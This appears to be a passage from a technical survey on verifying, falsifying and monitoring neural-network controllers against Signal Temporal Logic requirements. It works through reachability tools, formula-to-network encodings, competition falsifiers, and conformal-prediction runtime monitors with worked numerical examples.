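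"Unknown" often means that the tool could prove the claim only for a smaller starting set. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor when the range of each of the six varying quantities was cut to a hundredth, which shrank the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume. It verified docking after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear speed limit. Another reason may be that the fastest start from the nearest position is only about 0.007 below the limit, as calculated earlier.

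The results in the pendulum row appear to contradict each other because the tools analysed different systems. The benchmark's network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next one. Immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model the pendulum enters the permitted range too late.

An aircraft benchmark shows how a simplification can hide a violation. Neural networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the requirement must hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response. Some tools can't handle all the choices, so the benchmark rules allow them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the first assumption and found a violation under the second. The requirement is therefore false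 for that climb rate, but a tool that checked only the middle choice would have missed the violation.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The results barely changed from 2025, except that JuliaReach ran faster. The tools are useful for small controllers that take positions and speeds as input, but they are far from verifying a car that steers from camera images. The requirements are also simple, with no "until" and almost no nesting.

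### Turning the formula into a network

A method for nearly all time-limited STL formulas comes from Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*. It relies on the fact that robustness is made of minima and maxima, which ReLU units can compute exactly:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

For x = 0.4 and y = 0.7, this is ½ (1.1 − 0 − 0 − 0.3) = 0.4. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum.

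The construction has three steps.

1. **Encode the formula.** A minimum over many samples becomes a tree of pairwise minima. For the clearances of trace A, the first layer reduces 3.0, 1.8, 0.6, 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.5, 2.5 to 1.8, 0.4, 1.2, 2.5. The next gives 0.4 and 1.2, and the last gives 0.4. A second tree computes the largest goal margin, 0.7, and a final unit takes the smaller of the two results. Eight samples need three layers and a thousand need ten. Nothing in this network is trained, since the formula fixes all its weights.
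2. **Unroll the closed loop.** Copies of the controller and the plant, one pair for each time step, form a long network that starts from s₀ and computes s₁, s₂ and so on. Each block also passes on all the earlier states, so the final output is the whole trace.
3. **Join the two.** The combined network receives a starting state and outputs one number, the robustness of the resulting trace. Verifying the formula now means showing that this output is positive for every input in I.

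The formula network receives the whole trace, so the method no longer loses the connection between a state and its past, and nested formulas need no special treatment. However, the predicates must be linear. The running example's h and g contain square roots, so its round regions would have to become polygons. The formulas must also use this method's version of until, which doesn't require the left-hand side to hold at the moment of arrival.

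If the plant is linear or itself a ReLU network, an exact analysis can compute the output's full range. It follows sets of inputs through the network and splits a set whenever a unit could be either on or off. The number of sets can grow exponentially, so there is also an approximate version that avoids splitting by enlarging the sets. Hashemi and colleagues ran both on several systems, with one step every 0.1 seconds:

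| System and formula | Horizon (steps) | Exact range of robustness | Time | Approximate range | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-variable system, reach-avoid | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three-variable system, reach-avoid | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
| Cruise control, recover a safe distance | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |

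For both reach-avoid tasks, the approximate range includes negative numbers, so the fast analysis could not prove the formula. The exact range shows that no violation exists.

The cruise-control proof has a large margin, but it shows only that the cars keep a safe distance, not how the controller recovers when they get too close. The formula requires that whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below a safe distance, it must exceed a slightly larger distance within three steps. If the gap had ever become unsafe, a robustness of at least 15.9 would require the difference between the actual and the safe gap to grow by almost 18 m in 0.3 seconds, which no car could manage. The gap must therefore have stayed safe throughout, which makes the formula vacuously true.

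To see how verification time depends on the formula, Hashemi and colleagues required a small system to visit several regions in order, each within a time window that starts at the previous visit. Verification took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 for three and 2,369 for four. When they moved the last window one step later, the exact range became −0.33 to 0.10, so at least one starting state violates the formula.

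Splitting the starting set can help here too. Hashemi and colleagues considered a controller with three layers of 30 units that had to steer a linear plant into ever smaller regions over 60 steps. They divided the square starting set into 25 parts and proved that the controller met the requirement from each one. The proofs took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes each, and about 4.3 hours in total.

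These proofs concern the plant model, which for the systems in the table is a network trained on at least a million simulated transitions. In the first reach-avoid task, the smallest margin is 0.015, so if the real system can deviate from the learned model by more than that, the proof does not guarantee that the real system satisfies the formula. Behaviour between steps also needs separate analysis.

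### Controllers with smooth activation functions

Many controllers use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU, so the exact analysis doesn't apply. For these, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the starting state by a distance d changes the robustness by at most L·d.

Suppose the robustness is computed at the corners of a small box of starting states, and the lowest value is r. If the box's diagonal is shorter than r/L, the robustness is positive everywhere in the box. The argument is the same as for clearances between samples, with the starting state in place of time and L in place of the top speed.

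If the lowest corner value is 0.4 and L is 4, the diagonal has to be shorter than 0.1. If the best available bound on L is 40, the diagonal has to be shorter than 0.01, which takes about a hundred times as many boxes in two dimensions. The algorithm splits any box that fails the test and stops with a counterexample if a corner has negative robustness.

In the simplest experiment, a system that could start anywhere in a unit square had to visit one region and then another. None of the first 4 boxes passed. In the next round, 8 of the 16 boxes passed, and the rest passed after one more split. The whole proof took 90 seconds.

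A quadrotor was much harder to verify. It had to reach one of two regions within one second (20 steps of 0.05 seconds) while avoiding a third. Hashemi and colleagues divided the set of starting states into 64 cubes. Most cubes took about 40 minutes each and some took longer, for a total of roughly 40 hours of computation.

They describe the method as sound, meaning that every proof is correct, and complete, meaning that the algorithm always finds an answer. Completeness can fail when the lowest robustness over the starting set is exactly zero. The boxes that contain this minimum then never pass and may never produce a negative corner, so the algorithm can keep splitting forever. For plants given by general nonlinear differential equations, the bounds on L were also too loose to give conclusive results.

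### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

Hybrid automata combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, as when a thermostat switches a heater on and off. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* presents STLmc, a tool that checks general STL formulas on such systems. STLmc encodes "this is a behaviour of the system, and it violates φ" as a logical formula with arithmetic, then uses an SMT solver to search for values that make the formula true. Any values the solver finds describe a counterexample.

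To guarantee that a requirement holds with margin ε, STLmc makes it stricter by ε and then needs only an ordinary true-or-false check of the stricter formula. With ε = 0.2, for example, the predicate h ≥ 0 becomes h ≥ 0.2.

The search covers only behaviours within a time limit and with at most N moments at which the system changes mode or a part of the formula changes its truth value. Trace C weaves across the edge of the goal region and changes the truth of g ≥ 0 seven times in seven seconds, so a search with N = 5 would miss it. In POSTECH's experiments, N was 20 for systems with linear motion, 10 for polynomial motion and 5 for motion given by differential equations, and the solver had an hour for each problem. If the solver finds no counterexample, the formula holds for all behaviours within the time limit and the limit N.

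### Could any controller satisfy the formula?

Deep reachability, as in the neural value function of Choi and colleagues described earlier, indicates whether any commands could satisfy the formula from a given state. This helps identify starting states from which no commands could work before training a controller, but it doesn't verify an existing controller.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of an over-approximation, because the network can give a false positive answer. The network is trained on solutions of the underlying differential equation at grid points and fills in the values between them. The training penalty makes it less likely to classify an infeasible state as feasible but can't rule this out. Choi and colleagues also assume that there are no disturbances.

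| Method | System | Formulas | A positive answer means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable sets | continuous physics with a neural controller | avoidance, and arrival at a common time | every trace of the model satisfies the formula |
| Formula as a network (Hashemi and colleagues) | plant in discrete steps, linear or a network | any with time limits and linear predicates | every sampled trace of the model satisfies it |
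| STLmc | hybrid automaton | general STL | no violation within the time limit and N changes |
| Deep reachability (Choi and colleagues) | known dynamics without disturbances | goals and constraints that don't restrict one another | some commands probably satisfy it |

### Falsification

Falsification needs only a simulator, which may be a black box. The search varies the simulator's inputs, such as the starting state, the road ahead or the sensor noise, and tries to lower the robustness of the resulting trace until it is negative.

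Suppose a tester can shift the obstacle sideways by up to half a metre. Trace A, with no shift, has a clearance robustness of 0.4. If a shift of 0.1 m to the left gives 0.47 and the same shift to the right gives 0.31, the search continues to the right and may find −0.02 at 0.45 m. A yes-or-no check would have returned "true" for the first three runs, without showing which direction to search.

Inputs that vary over time need a finite description. A common choice is to divide a signal into constant segments, so that a throttle signal with ten segments becomes ten numbers. The search then cannot find a violation that requires eleven changes of throttle.

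One violating trace refutes the claim that the model always satisfies the formula, but no number of satisfying traces can prove it. A violation found in simulation should still be checked, because simulators make numerical errors. In the ARCH-COMP competition, when a random simulation violates a requirement, the tool CORA recomputes that run with reachable sets before reporting the violation. Even a confirmed violation applies only to the model, and an unrealistic simulator can produce failures that the real vehicle doesn't have.

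A search may need hundreds of simulations, which is a problem when the simulator is slow. A common solution is to search on a fast approximation (a surrogate) and then test the result on the original system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns such a surrogate and uses optimal control to generate candidate traces.

A search can also get stuck repeating similar inputs. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), FalsifyAI was the first falsifier to use coverage for systems with neural controllers. Coverage measures how much of a network's range of behaviour the tests have exercised. FalsifyAI's outer loop uses coverage to choose inputs that lead to new behaviour, and its inner loop searches near each of those inputs for lower robustness.

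### Falsifying a system that sees

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) considers an automatic braking system in which a neural network detects obstacles in camera images. The car must always stay at least 5 m from the obstacle, written □[0,T](dist − 5 ≥ 0). The camera makes the search space enormous, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 values.

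Their method first leaves out the images altogether. It analyses the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right and with another that is always wrong. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and the test lasts 4 seconds. With perfect vision it stops after 25 m, so it is safe if it starts at least 30 m away. If it never detects the obstacle, it travels 80 m and is safe only from 85 m. This gives three cases:

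| Starting distance | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | Does the real classifier matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 30 m | violates | violates | no, the car can't stop in time |
| 30 m to just under 85 m | safe | violates | yes |
| 85 m or more | safe | safe | no, the test ends first |

Only the middle range, which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty, needs images. A second program generates pictures with obstacles at those distances and looks for classification errors. The method then simulates the complete system on the cases that produced errors, because an error may not cause a violation. A car that misses an obstacle for one frame at 80 m can still stop if it detects the obstacle in the next frame.

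The second program also avoids searching over pixels, by describing each picture with three numbers between 0 and 1: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. It samples the resulting cube using sequences designed to leave smaller gaps than random points do. It then uses the results to build a simple approximation of the classifier, which shows where errors cluster.

Dreossi and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, using 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often. AlexNet did better when the car was in a lane than when it was in the middle of the road, perhaps because few of its training pictures showed a car there. The search also found an isolated error by Inception-v3, surrounded by correct answers, when the car was very close, left of centre and in medium light. On 300 random test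 pictures, the approximations disagreed with the classifiers about 9 per cent of the time for AlexNet and 17 per cent for Inception-v3, so they can guide the search for errors but can't replace running the classifier.

The images vary in only three ways, and the cube includes neither rain nor trailers, so a classifier that fails on either would pass. The search is manageable because an engineer decides in advance which differences between images matter.

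### Comparing falsifiers

ARCH-COMP also has a falsification category, with eight tools in 2026. Under the rules in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers then rerun the reported inputs for the benchmarks that their checking software supports.

One benchmark is a neural controller that holds a magnet at a chosen height. The height, Pos, may differ from the reference, Ref, by up to 0.005 + β·|Ref|. Whenever the error is larger, the magnet must return to this tolerance within two seconds and stay there for one second:

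□[1,37](error too large → ◇[0,2]□[0,1](error within tolerance)).

With β = 0.03 and freely chosen input signals, random testing found a violation in all ten attempts, after 39 simulations on average. ForeSee, a tool that uses the formula's structure to guide its search, also succeeded every time but needed 73 simulations on average. When β was loosened slightly to 0.04, random testing found no violations in ten attempts totalling 15,000 simulations, while ForeSee found violations in nine of its ten attempts, after 326 simulations on average. A tester relying on random inputs could easily have concluded that the controller was fine.

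The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. ATheNA combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement. This can be effective, but the engineer needs to know the model. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to produce violations. GLLMPro prompts a language model with the formula and the robustness of earlier tests to generate new inputs. It discards invalid or repeated inputs and simulates the rest.

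When the organisers checked the reported violations, they could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results. FalCAuN evaluates formulas at discrete instants, and as discussed under sampling, an "eventually" formula can fail on the samples but hold on the full signal.

When a search finds no violation, an engineer may still want to know how likely one is. Part-X, an algorithm in the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the input space into regions and concentrates its simulations where violations seem possible. It gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

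## Satisfaction under uncertainty: probabilities and run-time prediction

In worst-case verification, a system fails if a single disturbance can make it violate the formula, however unlikely that disturbance is. An engineer who would accept one failure in ten thousand drives needs probabilities to specify that requirement.

With random disturbances, the same controller and starting state can produce many different traces. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system by a probability distribution over traces. A formula φ then holds with some probability P(φ), and its robustness ρ is a random variable.

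The probability of satisfying a formula does not measure how severe the failures are. Suppose two controllers achieve a robustness ρ of 0.4 in 96 per cent of drives. In the other 4 per cent, the first has −0.2 and the second has −1.0. Both satisfy the formula with probability 0.96. Qin and colleagues use two risk measures from finance, which apply to a cost such as −ρ. The value-at-risk at level 0.95 is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. Requiring it to be at most 0 is the same as requiring P(ρ ≥ 0) ≥ 0.95. It is −0.4 for both controllers. The conditional value-at-risk distinguishes them because it averages the cost over the worst 5 per cent of drives. It is 0.08 for the first controller and 0.72 for the second.

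### One probability for the formula, or one for each predicate

A specification can attach a probability to the whole formula. *SENTIL* (2026), a monitoring tool, writes this as P≥p(φ), meaning that a random trace satisfies φ with probability at least p. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) instead attaches a probability to each predicate at each instant. In its Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL), "always" only repeats the predicate's probability requirement at every instant.

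The eight samples of the running example illustrate the difference. Suppose the vehicle is outside the unsafe zone with probability 0.99 at each sample. Then "always, h ≥ 0 with probability at least 0.99" is true. But if the samples are independent, the probability that all eight are safe is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. Without independence, it can range from 0.92, if failures never coincide, to 0.99, if they always do. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole drive regardless of how the failures depend on each other, each sample needs to be safe with probability at least 0.99875.

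Longer tasks widen the gap. *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021) gives the example of a robot that must satisfy each safety boundary with 99 per cent confidence at each instant until it reaches a target, which may take 240 instants. If failures were independent, the probability of staying within a given boundary for all 240 instants would be about 9 per cent. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably much higher, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

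For "eventually", the per-predicate version can be stricter. If half of all drives are in the goal region only at t = 5 and the other half only at t = 6, every drive reaches the goal, so P(◇[0,7](g ≥ 0)) = 1. But the probability that the vehicle is in the goal region is at most 0.5 at any single instant.

Per-predicate probabilities are popular because a controller can compute with them. If the clearance h has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then P(h ≥ 0) ≥ 0.95 is equivalent to μ − 1.645σ ≥ 0, which is an ordinary predicate. With μ = 0.4 m, it is true for σ = 0.2 m and false for σ = 0.3 m. Sadigh and Kapoor use this for a simulated quadrotor that must fly under a ceiling whose exact position is unknown. A classifier learns the ceiling's position from sensor data, and the quadrotor must be in the safe region with probability above 0.95 at every instant. As the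 quadrotor gathers data, σ changes, and so does the constraint.

Their negation is unusual because it reverses the inequality inside the probability. If h is positive with probability 0.6, then neither "h is positive with probability above 0.95" nor its negation, "h is negative with probability above 0.95", is true. Several logics also share the name PrSTL. *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines another, and *SENTIL* uses the name for its whole-formula version, so a reader has to check where the probability is attached.

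### From many drives to the current one

Statistical model checking estimates P(φ) by sampling traces and counting how many satisfy the formula. For example, if 1,000 independent simulations contain no violation, the probability of violation is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

This describes drives in general, but a passenger cares about the current one. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, point out that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 may currently be in one of its unsafe runs. In one of their examples, a system satisfies its requirement half the time, but after the first 100 steps it is usually possible to predict whether a given run will satisfy it. The robust satisfaction intervals described earlier assume nothing about the future, so they would often leave the verdict "unknown". Prediction can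 give an earlier verdict, provided the monitor has a measure of how reliable the prediction is.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into a bound on its next error. The method of Lindemann and colleagues works as follows for a formula φ, a fixed time t and an allowed failure probability δ:

1. Record many complete traces. Train a predictor on some of them, and set the rest aside for calibration.
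2. Cut each calibration trace off at time t, let the predictor fill in the rest, and compute the robustness of φ on the result.
3. Subtract the robustness of the real trace. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the n errors from lowest to highest and let C be the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. During operation, predict the rest of the current trace, compute its robustness and subtract C. Raise an alarm if the result is not positive.

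With 99 calibration traces and δ = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose C is 0.25 m. If the predicted robustness is 0.4, the lower bound is 0.15 and the monitor raises no alarm. If the predicted robustness is 0.2, the lower bound is −0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm, even though the prediction satisfies the formula.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new trace's unknown error among the 99 known ones. If nothing distinguishes the new trace from the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 0.95 (ties can only raise this). The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but its large errors make C large, which causes more alarms. A 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 19 calibration traces, since with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list of errors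 and C is infinite.

The guarantee can hold even if the lower bound is wrong for some traces, as long as such traces are rare enough. In the running example, traces A and B are identical up to t = 5, so a predictor that uses only these samples must give the same answer for both. Suppose it predicts a robustness of 0.4 for □[0,7](h ≥ 0). The lower bound of 0.15 is right for trace A but wrong for trace B, which enters the unsafe zone two seconds after t = 5.

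### What the 95 per cent refers to

The proof assumes that the calibration traces and the new trace are exchangeable. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines this to mean that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent drives from the same distribution meet this condition. It usually fails for overlapping stretches of one drive, or if the controller is retrained between the calibration drives and the new one.

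The probability is an average over the new trace and the choice of calibration traces. For one set of 99 calibration traces, the true coverage may be 93 or 97 per cent. The probability is also an average over situations, so if 5 per cent of drives are in heavy rain, the bound could fail on all of those and hold on all the others.

Lindemann and colleagues state their theorem as "φ holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the predicted robustness exceeds C", but the probability is unconditional. For δ = 0.05, the probability that the monitor raises no alarm and the drive violates φ is at most 5 per cent. Among drives without an alarm, the violation rate can be higher. If only 2 per cent of all drives violate φ, even a monitor that never raises an alarm meets this bound, so δ must be well below the overall violation rate to be useful.

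The guarantee also applies to only one time t. A monitor that repeats the procedure every second has a new chance to be wrong each time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a bound that holds simultaneously at all times in an episode from one that holds at a randomly chosen time. A monitor that is wrong at exactly one step in every 20-step episode has a 95 per cent chance of being right at a randomly chosen step, but no chance of being right throughout an episode.

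### Finding out which part of the formula is at risk

Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on a simulated F-16 fighter, whose altitude had to stay at or above 750 m for the next 200 time steps (two seconds). They used 5,680 calibration traces and δ = 0.05. The error stayed within the bound on 96 of 100 test traces, and the monitor passed no trace that violated the requirement.

A single bound on robustness doesn't show which predicate is likely to fail, or when. Their indirect method first bounds the error of the predicted state at each future step and then computes the lowest robustness within those bounds. As with the eight safe instants, all 200 bounds must hold at once, so the method divides δ by 200, which raises the minimum number of calibration traces from 19 to 3,999. They had only 200 calibration traces for a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator, so they tested only the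 direct method there.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) scales the prediction error at each time step by its typical size there and uses only the largest scaled error from each trace. A single quantile of these largest errors then covers all the steps at once, so the allowed failure probability doesn't have to be divided among them.

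Hoxha and colleagues apply conformal prediction to monitors whose only input is camera images. Their network estimates the robustness of a fixed list of simple past-time formulas, such as "the clearance has been positive for the last K steps". Taking minima and maxima of these estimates gives an estimate for any combination of the formulas with "and" and "or". Since minima and maxima never enlarge an error, one calibration covers all the combinations, and users can change the requirement without retraining the network. An alternative version estimates only the current predicate values and stores them. It gave tighter bounds over short windows, but the first version's bounds were up to four times tighter over long ones. Both versions reached the target coverage on driving data from Waymo.

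### When deployment differs from calibration

Engineers usually calibrate in a simulator or on data from earlier drives, so exchangeability fails to some degree. Zhao and colleagues assume a known limit ε on how much the distribution can change. One of their measures of this change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, they correct for the change by replacing 1 − δ with 1 − δ + ε. With 99 calibration traces, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, C becomes the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If ε is as large as δ, C is infinite and the monitor always raises an alarm.

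In a simplified F-16 example with a coverage target of 80 per cent, the standard deviation of the altitude noise was increased from 3 to 3.5 feet. The ordinary direct method fell short of the target, but the corrected one, with ε = 0.142, reached it.

Even a small physical change can exceed the allowance. In Zhao and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, the box starts within a square of side 0.2, and the change shifts this square by 0.01 in each of two directions. The total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is about 0.10, so a 95 per cent guarantee based on this figure would be impossible. The distance between the prediction errors may be smaller, and they estimate it from traces of the changed system. An engineer who has not yet deployed the system has no such traces and has to guess ε.

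Total variation distance doesn't depend on how far values move. If every prediction error were 0.20 m in the simulator and 0.21 m on the road, this distance would be 1, its maximum. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance instead, which is at most η if the outcomes of the two distributions can be paired so that no pair differs by more than η. The correction adds η to the threshold. With η = 0.05 m, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the bound in the worked example falls from 0.15 to 0.10. The paper isn't about STL, but the correction applies to the error in predicted robustness because that error is a single number.

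Qin and colleagues compare two systems trace by trace. They run both on the same random input and require the resulting traces to stay within a distance ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a simulated vehicle has a clearance robustness above 0.3 with probability 0.97, and the real vehicle stays within 0.3 m of the simulated one with probability 0.98. Then the real vehicle satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.95, because the probability that at least one of these conditions fails is at most 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

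Other work from 2026 needs either a limit on the shift or data from deployment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, learn STL formulas from traces. They use a small deployment dataset to estimate how much more likely each kind of trace is in deployment than in training, and weight the calibration errors accordingly. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) assumes a limit on the shift, as Zhao and colleagues do. Its method triggers a safety override when the lowest robustness within the enlarged bounds is negative.

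### A monitor that adjusts as it goes

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, assume no limit on the distribution shift. They also argue against the common approach of raising an alarm whenever an input looks unfamiliar. When they changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a pole-balancing task, many of the traces were very unlike the training data, yet the neural controller often kept the pole up.

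Their monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction, which changes δ after each step:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t).

Here δ is the target miss rate, δ_t is the value in use, and e_t is 1 if the latest known error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss (e_t = 1) lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which raises the threshold, and a hit (e_t = 0) increases δ_t by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which pushes the miss rate towards 10 per cent regardless of the data.

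This guarantee is an average over time. Under the bound, the number of misses in T steps can exceed a tenth of T by up to 21. A run of 200 steps could therefore have 41 misses instead of 20, and they may all occur in the one corner where the car is about to crash. The monitor also can't detect an error until the five predicted steps have passed, so it responds late to a sudden change.

A higher threshold causes more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues add incremental learning. The monitor saves traces it predicted badly, trains extra predictors on them and chooses the most suitable predictor at each moment.

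They tested the monitor in two simulations with neural controllers. A small F1Tenth race car drove around a square hallway using 21 laser range readings, and they removed some of the readings or added noise. A second car, trained on a track with one other vehicle, had to race among up to five. The requirement was to keep a minimum distance from every obstacle over the next five steps. The table converts their results for the severest changes into the percentage of violations the monitor missed and the percentage of alarms that were false:

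| Method | Five readings missing: missed / false | Noisy readings: missed / false | Five other cars: missed / false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | 52 / 0 | 21 / 3 | 18 / 29 |
| Conformal | 44 / 15 | 10 / 21 | 10 / 33 |
| Robust conformal (Zhao and colleagues) | 55 / 13 | 37 / 13 | 23 / 29 |
| Adaptive conformal | 44 / 8 | 4 / 39 | 3 / 46 |
| Adaptive conformal with incremental learning | 6 / 24 | 2 / 21 | 2 / 41 |

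The full method missed the fewest violations in every column and gave nearly the maximum warning of five steps, but between a fifth and two fifths of its alarms were false. With five readings missing, adaptation alone missed as many violations as ordinary conformal prediction, so the improvement came from the new predictors. Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned these on data from the changed conditions, so the monitor was no longer being tested under entirely new conditions.

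The robust method's poor results are surprising, because on the same calibration data its threshold can't be lower than the ordinary method's. Its results varied widely over the ten trials. Its guarantee didn't apply, because the estimated shift was above 0.1 in every setting, which is more than the method can handle at 90 per cent coverage.

In both tests, the monitor received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. On a real vehicle, a perception network would have to estimate these positions. If it failed to detect a pedestrian, both the predicted robustness and the "true" robustness used to correct the threshold would be calculated without that pedestrian.

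### When a proof is available and when only statistics are

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable sets | a model with bounded disturbances | every trace of the model satisfies φ |
| Probabilistic model checking | a stochastic model of a restricted kind | the probability of φ in the model |
| Statistical model checking | independent sample traces | an estimate of that probability, with a confidence level |
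| Conformal prediction | a predictor and exchangeable calibration traces | a robustness bound for the current trace, wrong with probability at most δ |

A proof over all behaviours covers every disturbance in its set, including rare ones and those an adversary chooses, but current tools can produce such proofs only for small controllers. Conformal prediction works with black-box systems and networks of any size, so for a car that steers from camera images it may be the only one of the four methods that can assess the drive in progress.

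Cairoli and colleagues combine the two approaches. Running a verification tool during operation is usually too slow, so they run it beforehand on many states and train a network to predict its results. They then use conformal prediction to identify which of the network's predictions are too uncertain to rely on. The network's predictions for new states have only a statistical guarantee, even if the training labels were proved correct.

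Statistical methods are weakest for very rare failures. To bound the current trace with a δ of one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration traces, all from the conditions where the vehicle will drive.
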